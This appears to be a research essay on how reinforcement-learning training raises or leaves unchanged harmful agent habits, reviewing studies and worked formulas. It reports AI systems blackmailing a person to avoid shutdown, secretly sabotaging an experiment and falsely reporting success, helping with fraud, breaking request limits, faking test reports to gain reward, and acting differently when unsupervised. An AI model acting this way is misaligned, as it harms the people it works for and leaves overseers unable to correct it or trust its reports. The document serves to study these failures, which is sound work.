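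The replicator equation gives the same policies at t = 10, because its solution is p(a) ∝ p₀(a) exp(Q(a)t), where t takes the place of 1/β. Stopping training early therefore works much like a penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that, in practice, explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a set distance.

The 86% depends on an assumption about why the clean route fails. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the formula for an agent's whole trajectories, so the factor exp(reward/β) applies to each complete attempt. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, and the harmful route passes 90% of the time and the clean route 50%. Suppose also that passing depends on the model's own later choices, such as whether it finds the last file that mentions the old port. Every passing attempt then gains the same factor, e¹⁰, and nearly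 all the probability ends up on passing attempts, in the proportions in which the starting policy produced them. The starting policy passes by the harmful route with probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 and by the clean route with probability 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225, so the harmful route ends up with 17% of the probability.

The penalised policy can reach that point because it also learns to carry out the clean route well. The figure of 86% applies when the clean route fails for reasons the model can't influence, and 17% when it fails through mistakes the model can learn to avoid. An ignored harm ends at 10% in both cases.

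### Graders that err at random

Rad and colleagues' result about graders that make random mistakes also applies to harms. They sort responses into good and bad and define J as the probability that the grader passes a good response minus the probability that it passes a bad one. If "bad" means harmful and "good" means clean, J is the reward gap with its sign reversed, so J is zero for an ignored harm and negative for a rewarded shortcut.

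In the paper's equation, the share p of bad responses changes at a rate proportional to −J × [p(1 − p)]², scaled by the spread of rewards in the group. Training reduces p when J is positive, leaves it unchanged when J is zero, and raises it when J is negative, however close J is to zero.

To test this, researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the grader's verdicts at random. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first try. The table gives the average of five runs at each setting, after 1,410 steps without a KL penalty.

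| J | Bad responses passed | Good responses failed | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

At J = 0, training left accuracy almost unchanged. At J = −0.1, where the reward gap favoured wrong answers by one tenth, the model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. The collapse may be partly due to a side effect that the researchers point out. A model that gets worse tends to write longer responses, and the training software gives no reward to responses over the length limit, which can lower the effective J further. Random errors are also less harmful than a real grader's consistent errors, which reward the same kind of mistake every time and so give the model something specific to learn.

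Adding a KL penalty to the equation replaces the all-or-nothing outcome with a stable rate between 0% and 100%. When J = 0, this rate equals the reference policy's rate. When J is negative, it is higher and approaches 100% as the penalty weakens.

### Drift from finite samples

The equations so far describe the expected update, but real training estimates it from a few attempts at a time. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) splits a GRPO update into the expected change and two errors. One error comes from which attempts the model happened to produce, and the other from comparing each attempt with its own small group instead of the true average. Both errors average out to zero, and together they cause neutral drift. Rad and colleagues calculate that the typical error is proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, so increasing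 the group size from 8 to 32 halves it.

Suppose half of all attempts succeed and a tenth of the successes are harmful. A group of eight attempts with four successes has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of containing no harmful success, in which case the update strengthens only harmless attempts. In the other groups, at least a quarter of the successes are harmful, so the update strengthens the harm more than its overall share of one tenth would warrant.

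The drift slows as the agent improves. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) shows that the gradient is zero for any group whose attempts all earn the same reward. At a pass rate of 90%, all eight attempts pass in 43% of groups of eight. At a pass rate of 99%, this happens in 92% of groups. How far an ignored harm drifts therefore depends on how long the agent spends getting some attempts in a group right and others wrong, not on the total length of training.

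The group average that GRPO subtracts from each reward is called a baseline, and other baselines can have different effects. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) show in *Beyond variance reduction* that if the baseline is below every reward, the update makes any sampled action more likely, however bad it is. They call this committal behaviour. In one experiment, the better of two actions earned a reward of 1 and the other earned 0. With a baseline of −1 and natural gradient training, 5%, 14% or 22% of runs ended on the worse action, depending on the step size.

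In experiments on a three-action problem that used the policy's average reward as the baseline, every run headed toward the best action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later proved that this baseline lets natural gradient updates estimated from samples reach the best policy, and that it does so by making the updates less aggressive rather than less noisy.

Training most resembles the jar of marbles, where each draw counts in favour of its own colour, when the baseline is below every reward. With a good baseline, each group of attempts changes the existing policy only slightly, whereas in genetic drift the sample becomes the new generation. Drift in training also fades when the rewards stop varying, while genetic drift continues until one variant has taken over. The jar favours neither colour on average, but the plain gradient favours the more common route,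 so it can turn a lead gained by luck into a lasting one. When Lochab and colleagues gave their three correct outputs equal starting shares, GRPO still concentrated on one of them, and which one was arbitrary. Two training runs from the same model could therefore end with quite different rates of an ignored harm.

A gene variant that has died out stays lost unless a new mutation brings it back. A language model's habit can return after it has vanished from the samples, because its softmax probability never reaches zero in finite time and because the model's behaviours share parameters, so training on other behaviours can make the habit more likely again.

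### Shortcuts the model hasn't found

A reward gap has no effect on a shortcut that the model never takes. Rad and colleagues point out that zero is a fixed point of their equation, so training can strengthen only approaches that the model already has some chance of producing. Lochab and colleagues put the practical threshold for a shortcut's share of attempts at about one divided by the number of attempts in a group. In groups of eight, a shortcut that the model takes in 0.1% of attempts turns up in only about one group in 125, and the other groups contain no direct evidence that it earns more reward.

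The table below shows the effect of the starting share when a shortcut worth 0.9 competes with a clean route worth 0.5 and no attempt takes the failing route. It assumes exact updates, with no sampling error.

| Shortcut's starting share | Time to parity, natural gradient | Time to parity, plain gradient | Final share with a penalty, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.4 | 31 | 74% |
| 1% | 11.5 | 135 | 36% |
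| 0.1% | 17.3 | 1,270 | 5% |

A shortcut that starts ten times rarer takes about six more units of time under the natural gradient and nearly ten times as long under the plain gradient. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) cites a proof that in tasks with many steps, the plain gradient can take exponentially long to get near the best policy, and attributes this to cases in which the best action starts very unlikely. With the penalty, the starting rate has a permanent effect. A gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds by 55, so a shortcut that starts below about 1.8% stays in the minority however long training continues.

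A safe starting rate therefore protects against a rewarded shortcut only for a time, unless a penalty holds the policy near its starting point. It can still be enough if the gap closes in that time, as it will when the model gets better at the clean route. Under the natural gradient, the total change in the log-odds is the area under the curve of the gap over time. If the gap starts at 0.4 and halves every two units of time, the area is 0.4 × 2 / ln 2, or about 1.15, which takes the odds from 1:9 to about 1:2.8. The harm rises from 10% to 26% of successes and stays there. By then it brings no extra reward, so an audit of the finished agent would classify it as an ignored harm, even though reward made it common. For the shortcut to make up half of successes, the gap would have to take at least 3.8 units to halve.

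Variety in the training tasks can change the outcome. Suppose a habit, such as killing whatever process is in the way, earns reward in many environments and every update to it carries over fully, while the skill of completing the task without it has to be learned separately in each. The habit's log-odds then grow by 1.15 per environment. It would reach even odds after two environments if it started at 1:9, and after about six if it started at 1:999. The number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of the habit's rarity, so a habit a hundred times rarer needs only four more. Real carry-over is only partial, so the true numbers would be higher.

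### What each case predicts

The rates below are again per opportunity or per successful attempt. Different situations need separate counts because a policy that can tell a busy port from a free one has, in effect, a separate set of logits for each. Killing the process earns more reward only where the process is in the way and the clean route is less reliable, so the rate of killing should rise there and stay flat elsewhere, except for carry-over between situations.

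Closing the loophole means changing the environment or the grader so that the harmful route no longer earns more reward than the clean one. Once the two routes earn equal reward, the log-odds of the harmful route stop rising under the natural gradient. They fall only if a penalty pulls the policy towards its starting point or if the harmful route now earns less than the clean one.

| Measurement | Ignored harm | Rewarded shortcut |
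|---|---|---|
| Rate per successful attempt during training | Stays near the starting rate under a natural gradient or a penalty; under a plain gradient, moves towards the more common habit | Rises, possibly after an early dip if the shortcut starts out rare |
| Where in the task it happens | Wherever the occasion arises, whether or not anything blocks the task | Mostly at obstacles where the clean route is slower or fails more often |
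| Closing the loophole | No effect, since there is none to close | The rise stops; the rate falls only if the harm now scores worse or a penalty pulls the policy back |
| Amount of training | Little change once nearly all attempts earn the same reward | Log-odds grow with the gap multiplied by training time, up to a ceiling if there is a penalty |
| Starting rate | Largely sets the final rate | Mainly sets the delay before the rise, and also the ceiling if there is a penalty |
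| Repeated runs from the same model | Scatter around the expected path | Move in the same direction once the model has found the shortcut |

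## Harms that reward ignores: where their rate comes from

When reward ignores a harm, how often the model commits it at the start of training is the best guide to how often the finished agent will. A developer therefore needs to know that starting rate, what set it and what could change it.

### Measuring a starting rate

Just before reinforcement learning, the developer runs the model many times, without training it, in situations where the harm is possible. The starting rate is the number of harmful runs divided by the number of runs in which the model had an opportunity to cause the harm.

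Small samples give little information about rare harms. If a model does no damage in 20 runs, the 95% Wilson interval (a standard error bar for a proportion) still allows a true rate of up to 16%. For zero in 200 runs, the limit is about 2%. Runs on similar tasks also give less information than the same number of independent runs. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* draws all its tasks from twelve templates, so its intervals use a smaller effective sample. Some models committed no duplicates in roughly 210 episodes but still had an upper limit of 9%, about what 40 independent episodes would give.

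The rate depends on the prompt and the tools as well as the model. That study shows how much for one mundane harm, repeating a write (a tool call that changes something, such as a card charge) after a timeout or error when the first attempt may have worked. Most earlier tests of how agents recover from tool failures scored only task success, so a double charge did not lower the agent's score.

The study covered 25,930 episodes on nine models. For some faults, the agent can look up whether the first write took effect before repeating it. For others, the first request is still in transit, so the lookup finds nothing and a repeat produces a duplicate once the first request arrives. The table gives the share of episodes with a duplicate, with 95% intervals for the faults where a lookup can show whether the write took effect.

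| Model | A lookup can settle it | First request still in transit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% (0–9) | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% (0–9) | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% (0–10) | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% (0–9) | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% (4–24) | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% (6–29) | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% (11–37) | 71% |
| MAI-Code-1.1 Flash | 43% (28–59) | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 (87% of the planned episodes) | 83% (68–92) | 84% |

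The first column is the better measure of care, because in the second an agent that checks conscientiously before retrying still causes a duplicate. Only agents that wait long enough, ask a person or give up avoid one.

The harness, the program that runs the model and passes its tool calls along, hardly affected the rate of duplicates. GPT-5.6 Sol caused duplicates in 35% to 37% of faulty episodes in a bare test harness and in three production ones (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI). The wording of the task had a large effect. Every task ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once, and removing it raised duplicates on the checkable faults from 12% to 22% across six models, with the stronger models going from 4% to 7% and the weaker ones from 29% to 51%. Letting agents attach a key to every write and its retries cut the overall rate from 28% to 4%. A developer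 should therefore measure the starting rate with the prompts and tools that training will use. The count should come from the service's records, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of episodes with a duplicate.

These figures come from released models, so they are starting rates only for later training. We can't tell from them whether the newer models check first because a grader rewarded it or because their training data included a lot of text about timeouts. Separating those explanations requires changing the training and measuring the effect on the rate.

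### Where Claude's blackmail came from

Anthropic did this for blackmail, a more extreme behaviour. In a fictional test, the model has an assigned goal and access to a company's email. It learns that someone is about to shut it down and that this person is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the person in up to 96% of runs. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test.

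The fuller account, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, starts with three possible explanations for the behaviour. Harmlessness training might have rewarded it by accident, capabilities training might have produced it as a side effect, or safety training might not have covered such situations, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. The researchers concluded that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools to use.

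Blackmail is an unusual ignored harm because ordinary training tasks presumably offer no chance to commit it. Reward then can't act on it directly, so the researchers had to look elsewhere for its source.

In a related test, where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. If faulty rewards had taught the behaviour, we would expect it to be strongest when the AI was named Claude, since that is the character that received the training. The result fits better with the idea that the model treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and has the AI behave as AIs in such stories usually do.

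The team then tried to change those expectations. They trained a base model (one that has only been pretrained) on fictional stories about AIs behaving well, then on ordinary chat examples. Misbehaviour fell, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger set of stories and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

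The researchers also ran a scaled-down version of the existing safety training on a smaller model, and the misbehaviour rate fell only slightly before levelling off. Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations much like those in the tests lowered the average rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%. A dataset about a tenth the size, in which Claude advises users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. In another experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions to chat-based training environments where the tools were never useful, and the model improved faster on the tests. This result is the most direct evidence for attributing the misbehaviour to chat-only training.

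I don't think all of this bears equally on the cause.

Stories about well-behaved AIs might suppress a habit wherever it came from, so a successful remedy is weak evidence about origins. The reinforcement learning experiment has a different weakness, which is that it used only environments that target harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues put four versions of a small model, three of them with extra alignment training, through reinforcement learning. The better-behaved versions stayed ahead, and even the baseline improved, which the team counts against both explanations that blame training. The run shows that those environments weren't teaching blackmail, but it provides little evidence about side effects from coding or office tasks graded on completion. The researchers also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

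A low rate of harm, even zero, on a scenario that resembles the training data is a poor estimate of the rate in other scenarios. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on close imitations of the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from the test it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and the 4.6 models, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods.

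Outside evidence also points to the gap between chats and tools. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested 19 open-weight models on simulated tasks such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. All scored poorly on safety, including four whose developers had given them safety training. They typically acted at the first opportunity instead of finding out what the right action was. This habit is much closer to recklessness than blackmail is, though Plaut didn't trace it to pretraining.

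Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make the general case for inheritance in *The Persona Selection Model*. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In one example, they began Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it with words about not revealing a secret goal. Claude completed the thought with making paperclips, the stock goal of rogue AIs in popular discussion. It is hard to imagine a grader rewarding this. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona selection model explains.

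### Other tendencies in summer 2026

By then, blackmail no longer appeared in Claude's results, but related tendencies persisted in the industry's models. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in simulated deployments of models from six developers, and found models secretly altering code, helping with fraud, mislabelling transcripts to influence later decisions, and coaching people to disclose confidential information.

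In one scenario, a research agent has objected to an experiment and lost the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In one run it replaced the experiment's data with zeros, then reported that the job had succeeded. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs. But open interference was common. Claude Opus 4.6, which doesn't blackmail, blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs and told the team.

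Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, since they had tuned the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also expressed suspicion that it was being tested. And an agent that overrides its instructions is hardly reckless in the sense of pursuing its task too narrowly. The fraud scenario is closer to that kind of recklessness. In one run, GPT-5.5 removed a $35,000 payment to a company's founder from a financial file at his request. In another, it recognised the problem and refused to send investors a misleading notice, so a single transcript could have led to either verdict on the model.

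### Ignored but not unchanged

Reinforcement learning adjusts parameters that many behaviours share, so an ignored harm can still become more common through carry-over.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) explains an AI's behavior in terms of cognitive patterns, meaning any computations inside the AI that influence its actions. A pattern's final influence depends partly on how much the consequences of its actions lead training to strengthen it. It also depends on "implicit priors", which cover everything else that makes some patterns more likely than others, including the effects of pretraining. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this process to Bayesian updating, and they don't expect selection to overwhelm the priors. Many current models probably finish training without ever trying some of the cheats that would have been rewarded, so they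 stay closer to the pretrained model.

An agent that needs a port already in use might free it by following a narrow pattern, "stop the process on the port this task needs", or a broad one, "remove whatever is in the way without asking whose it is". Both patterns earn the same reward on this task, but the broad one also leads the agent to empty other people's folders when they are in the way.

Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that training favors broad patterns because a pattern that applies in many environments gets more updates than one that applies in a few, and can also apply in new situations. They acknowledge that training may offer so few kinds of reward that a collection of narrow habits does just as well.

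The account has been easier to illustrate than to test. They acknowledge that training history may matter, because a model penalised early for a cheat may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward. A reader objected that a preference for speed isn't a prior if being slow lowers reward, as it does under a step limit. In a later clarification, one author said the account leaves out the effects of an AI's own reflection, possibly the dominant influence on its motivations, and stressed that identical behaviour in training can come from motivations that lead to different behaviour afterwards. For example, two agents may free the port in the same way but treat the folder quite differently.

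Marks and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism, the persona selection model, in which training on a response makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it. They point to experiments in which training a model to write insecure code also led it to say it wanted to harm people. The wider effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because following an instruction is not a sign of bad character. By the same reasoning, rewarding an agent for killing a colleague's process should affect its other behavior more than rewarding it for killing a process it had permission to kill.

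### A formula for carry-over

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, state the condition for carry-over mathematically. They assume that the model first picks one of several approaches, each with a fixed chance of success and a fixed chance of safe behaviour, and that training has a KL penalty. As in the earlier derivation, training multiplies the probability of an approach by w = exp(Q/β), up to a common factor. If s is the approach's rate of harm, then

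change in the harm rate = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

with both terms computed under the starting policy. Cho and colleagues present the right-hand side as an upper bound on the size of the change, but under their assumptions the two are equal. If harm and success are independent across approaches, the covariance is zero and the rate stays put.

Suppose an agent starts out hasty in 20% of attempts and careful in 80%. It empties the shared folder in half of its hasty attempts and 5% of its careful ones, so it starts out emptying the folder in 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14% of all attempts. Emptying the folder never affects the reward, but hasty attempts earn an average reward of 0.9, because they clear obstacles quickly, and careful ones earn 0.7. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of haste by e², about 7.4. Haste then rises to 65% of attempts, and the agent empties the folder in 34%.

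An auditor who edited the deletion into a finished run would correctly find no change in reward, but the rate of deletion can still rise during training. That rise depends on the agent being hasty or careful throughout an attempt. If it could learn to be hasty at the port while staying careful at the folder, the rate would stay at 14%. The rate also can't exceed 50%, because even an agent that was always hasty would empty the folder only half the time.

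Plaut's experiments suggest that real models have something like this shared setting. Across the runs he collected for training, safety and helpfulness scores were almost uncorrelated (R² = 0.01), and some runs scored well on both. But when he trained models on safety, helpfulness, or both in various orders, the models' scores fell roughly along one line (R² = 0.77), and models that became more helpful became less safe. Even training on both at once only moved models along that line.

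### How far training moves the rest of the model

Evidence that reinforcement learning changes a model conservatively counts against carry-over. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared GRPO, using a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, with fine-tuning on supplied examples. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then retested it on unrelated benchmarks. Both methods reached similar scores on the new tasks, but reinforcement learning left the old scores nearly unchanged, while the fine-tuned model lost much of its old ability.

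They attribute this to the source of the training data. Reinforcement learning reweights the model's own outputs, while fine-tuning trains it to imitate outputs from another source. A variant trained only on the model's own correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO did, so penalising failures wasn't the reason GRPO forgot so little.

Their theorem says that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the policy closest in KL divergence to the starting one, among policies that always succeed. That policy keeps successful outputs in their original proportions, as the natural gradient does. The proof treats training as repeatedly keeping the successful outputs and refitting the policy to them. The plain gradient on a table of routes doesn't do exactly this.

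Even if training keeps the policy close to its starting point overall, a rare harm can grow. By the measure that Shenfeld and colleagues found most predictive of forgetting, raising a pass rate from 50% to 90% moves the policy by about 0.51. Raising a harm from 1% to 5% of attempts moves it by about 0.025, roughly a twentieth as far. Their tests covered knowledge and skills, not harmful habits, and they don't know whether the pattern holds for frontier models.

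Studies disagree about whether reasoning training weakens a model's safety training. Cho and colleagues found that models of 7 and 32 billion parameters kept their safety guardrails on five sets of harmful prompts after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that GRPO raised toxicity less than fine-tuning did but produced the largest increases in stereotyping. GRPO also made refusals erratic. One GRPO-trained model refused 15.77% of harmless ethics questions, against 0.52% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) cites several findings that reasoning models without dedicated safety training are less safe than the models they started from. These findings all concern what a model says in answer to a prompt. Training on mathematics problems gives a model no chance to delete a colleague's files, so even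 a study that finds no loss of safety leaves open what happens to an agent that can delete them.

Plaut trained agents for safety and then for helpfulness, scoring helpfulness without regard to risk. The agents kept 84% of their safety advantage over models trained on helpfulness alone, although he had expected the later training to wipe it out. However, he used DPO on a fixed set of recorded runs and never graded the models' own attempts during training, so they had no chance to discover a shortcut. He cites earlier studies of search agents in which helpfulness training did weaken safety. In a controlled study that let models practise on a task reward, violations that earned them nothing also became more common.

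## Harmful shortcuts that pay: what training does to them

Training should make a rewarded shortcut more common, and the increase should be fastest where the shortcut earns the most extra reward. Testing this requires tasks where that extra reward is known for certain before training starts, because otherwise a rise in the harm could have some other cause. Shen built such tasks.

### Tasks with a guaranteed gap

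In each of these tasks, the agent can finish within the stated rules, but some run that breaks them scores higher than any run that keeps them. Shen confirms the first point by carrying out a rule-keeping run with the same tools the agent will have. The second is harder to confirm because nobody can try every rule-keeping run, so Shen calculates a score that no such run can exceed. For one group of tasks, that means solving an easier version, which drops the required order of jobs and the capacity limits of individual accounts but keeps the deadline and the total allowance. Anything the agent can achieve within the rules of the real task it could also achieve in the easier one, so the best score there is a ceiling. If a run that breaks a rule beats the ceiling, the gap is certain and the violation counts as profitable. In a task about releasing billing software, the best rule-keeping run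 did all the work and scored 0.87, while a run that also did all the work but made unauthorised requests and published out-of-date evidence scored 0.91.

The main results come from the API task, which involves computing jobs with a limited number of requests to an external service. Each task comes in two versions that differ only in the request allowance stated in the instructions. The jobs, capacities, deadline, goal and scoring are the same, so the same run earns the same reward in both. The version with the large allowance shows what the agent can do, and the one with the small allowance shows whether it respects the limit. The checker counts every request in the history, so an agent can't hide excess requests by spreading them over several accounts.

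### More work and more violations

Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, with GRPO. One copy received only the task reward, while another received the task reward minus 1 for any run that broke a rule at any point. The table gives results on 24 API tasks, with 48 attempts at each allowance.

| | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
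| Any violation, small allowance | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Profitable violation, small allowance | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Completed without a violation, small allowance | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Real work, small allowance | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Real work, large allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

All three policies reached the minimum goal in every attempt under the small allowance, so the rise in violations doesn't come from the agent getting further into its tasks. The agent also became more capable. Under the large allowance, where extra requests are legitimate, real work rose from 0.834 to almost 1. A developer who tracked only reward and verified work would have seen only improvement.

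Training on task reward reinforced the violations that beat the ceiling and left almost none of the others. Before training, 6 of the 48 attempts contained a violation that beat the ceiling and 7 contained one that did not. After training, the counts were 34 and 2. The numbers are small, and some of the change may reflect skill, because an agent that uses its extra requests better can turn a violation that falls short into one that beats the ceiling.

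Training also led to violations on nine API tasks where the untrained model had stayed within the limit in all 36 attempts. The trained model broke the limit in 32 of 36 attempts, and gained reward by doing so each time. Reward can't reinforce what a model never does, but the untrained model may have broken the limit occasionally on these tasks, since zero in 36 is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. The model also broke the limit on similar tasks, where reward could reinforce the habit.

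In another family of tasks, the agent repairs software and publishes test evidence, and its score depends on the published reports. Violations rose from 1 of 48 attempts to all 48. The agent learned to raise its score through the reports, and real repair work fell from 0.926 to 0.208 even when the rules were looser. Training reinforced both this behavior, which is reward hacking in the sense of Amodei and colleagues, and the API violations, which are side effects because the extra work is genuine.

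### When only some tasks offer the shortcut

Few developers would train only on tasks that reward rule-breaking, so Shen also mixed these conflict tasks with ordinary ones, which are the same tasks with the large allowance. Two policies trained on the same 64 cases, with conflict in a quarter of the cases for the first policy and in all of them for the second. On new API tasks with a small allowance, the first policy committed profitable violations in 18.8% of attempts and the second in 81.3%.

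With further training, the quarter mixture's violation rate reached 97.9% on the API task after 128 updates, and 83.3% on a related task about allocating a budget over several periods. A developer who had stopped earlier might have thought the mixture nearly harmless, since the untrained model's rate was 12.5%. The run used 256 tasks with eight attempts each, so roughly 64 conflict tasks and 512 attempts at them were enough to teach the violation. Lowering the share of conflict tasks mostly delayed the violation, much as a low starting rate does.

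The ordinary tasks may have contributed to the rise. Under a large allowance, heavy use of the service is legitimate and earns more reward, so those tasks also reinforce making many requests, and the agent must learn separately when to hold back. The study includes no policy trained on ordinary tasks alone, so it can't show how much of the rise requires conflict tasks. Some of it evidently does, since the all-conflict policy broke the limit far more often after the same amount of training.

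### Penalising violations early and late

When Shen applied the penalty from the start, violations fell below the untrained model's rate, and the agent still learned to do more work. Under the large allowance, it made more requests than the small one would have permitted in 93.8% of attempts, up from 68.8% before training, so it had not simply learned to use the service less.

The effect of the penalty also carried over to rules not included in training. Under a new rule that gave each account its own limit, the penalised policy committed profitable violations in 3 of 96 attempts, compared with 15 for the untrained model and 75 for the policy trained on task reward alone.

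Repairing a policy that had already learned the violation was much harder. Shen took one policy trained on task reward and continued its training in two runs, one with the penalty and one without. On the API task, the policy broke a rule in 44 of 48 attempts without the penalty and in 34 of 48 with it. When training penalised violations from the start, 4 of 48 attempts broke a rule, though on a somewhat different set of tasks.

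A likely explanation is that GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. If every attempt in a group breaks a rule, the penalty lowers all their rewards by the same amount and no advantage changes. At a violation rate of 44 in 48, about half of all groups of eight would contain no clean attempt. As a rewarded harm spreads during training, fewer clean attempts remain for a penalty to favour.

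### Violations that did not pay

Shen also tested the policies trained on the API and allocation tasks on kinds of work that were not in their training. In one workflow, the agent processes batches of data, patches a piece of software, has it checked and approved, and publishes it. After a check has passed, the owner changes the rule the check was based on, and later a review changes the terms of approval. The software is still correct, but the agent must renew the report and the approval before publishing. The table shows how many attempts finished without a violation.

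| Unfamiliar setting | Attempts | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing evidence, 32 tasks | 64 | 43 | 34 | 57 |
| The same with permissions that also change | 64 | 27 | 29 | 36 |
| Warehouse version | 48 | 37 | 25 | 42 |
| Finance version | 48 | 27 | 16 | 40 |
| Manufacturing version | 48 | 28 | 17 | 40 |
| Public services version | 48 | 13 | 16 | 22 |

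The study presents these results as evidence that safe habits carry over, and the last column supports that. The two columns before it bear on whether breaking rules raises reward. On the changing-evidence tasks, the policy trained on task reward broke a rule in 30 of 64 attempts, but only 6 of those violations raised its reward. All the policies did all the real work. In an earlier test with eight such tasks, reward hardly depended on whether the agent kept the rules. Under the strict rules, the untrained model's average reward was 0.703, and it finished without a violation in 9 of 16 attempts. The policy trained on task reward averaged 0.706 with 7 such attempts, and the penalised policy averaged 0.698 with 15.

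The agent had never trained on these tasks, so reward cannot have directly reinforced its use of stale approvals. Any effect of training must have carried over from other tasks. Most of the violations earned no extra reward, so this effect looks like a general loosening about rules, not just a learned tendency to break them when doing so earns more.

That reading has several weaknesses. The fall from 43 of 64 to 34 of 64 is 14 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9, so chance could explain it. The four rewritten versions add support, since clean completions fell from 105 of 192 before training to 74 after. But those versions share the same 24 underlying cases and the same two policies, and clean completions rose in the public services version. Every task in the main set has some profitable violation, so some of the unprofitable violations may be failed attempts at the profitable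 one. A violation that scores below the ceiling can still score above the agent's usual clean run.

Here too, without a policy trained only on ordinary tasks for comparison, we can't tell whether rewarding violations made the agent careless about approvals or whether any training for speed and output would have done the same.

Two smaller results from the same study differ on whether the violations that carry over to new tasks are profitable. Shen trained one policy on other software-repair tasks and tested it where automated checks must write their own reports. In 2 of 24 attempts, it repaired everything, ran the checks, and then replaced the truthful passing reports by hand. The untrained model never did this, and the replacement gained nothing. Shen trained another policy only on the task with the published test evidence and tested it on the allocation task. Profitable overspending rose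 from 15 to 20 of 48 attempts, while unprofitable overspending rose only from 14 to 16. On a second set of allocation tasks, profitable violations rose from 20 to 28 of 62, while unprofitable ones went from 19 to 18. This policy mainly carried over an inclination towards profitable violations.

### The strategy the model finds first

Shen's violations earned more reward than any permitted strategy, but training can also settle on a harm that doesn't. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues into text and used GRPO to train language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of them, not including the box-pushing grid. The prompts gave the grid and the available moves but stated no goal or safety rule.

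In a grid called Absent Supervisor, a short path to the goal crosses a tile where the agent loses points only if a supervisor is present. A hidden score deducts points for the crossing in both cases. The trained models took the short path when the supervisor was absent. At 14 billion parameters, visible reward reached about 40 and the hidden score about 25. At 7 billion, two of three runs ended with a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, and the third stalled.

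Boat Race is closer to an ignored harm than it first appears. The agent is supposed to complete laps of a small track, and it earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models stepped back and forth over one arrow, which earned them about 22 visible points and a hidden score near zero. Çağatan and Zhao describe completing laps as the best strategy, which the models never sampled. It is best by the hidden score, but the two strategies earn nearly the same visible reward. A larger model that completed laps without any training earned about 24 visible points and 48 hidden ones. If that comparison holds for the trained models, the visible reward gave little advantage to either strategy, and the models kept stepping back and forth because they found that strategy first.

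In Island Navigation, reaching the goal earns far more reward than stepping into the water, but the smaller models learned to head for the water, even though nothing in the grid is hidden from them. Stepping into the water ends the episode and each step loses a point, so a model that wanders aimlessly scores lower than one that drowns at once. The models rarely reached the goal, so the update compared only bad attempts.

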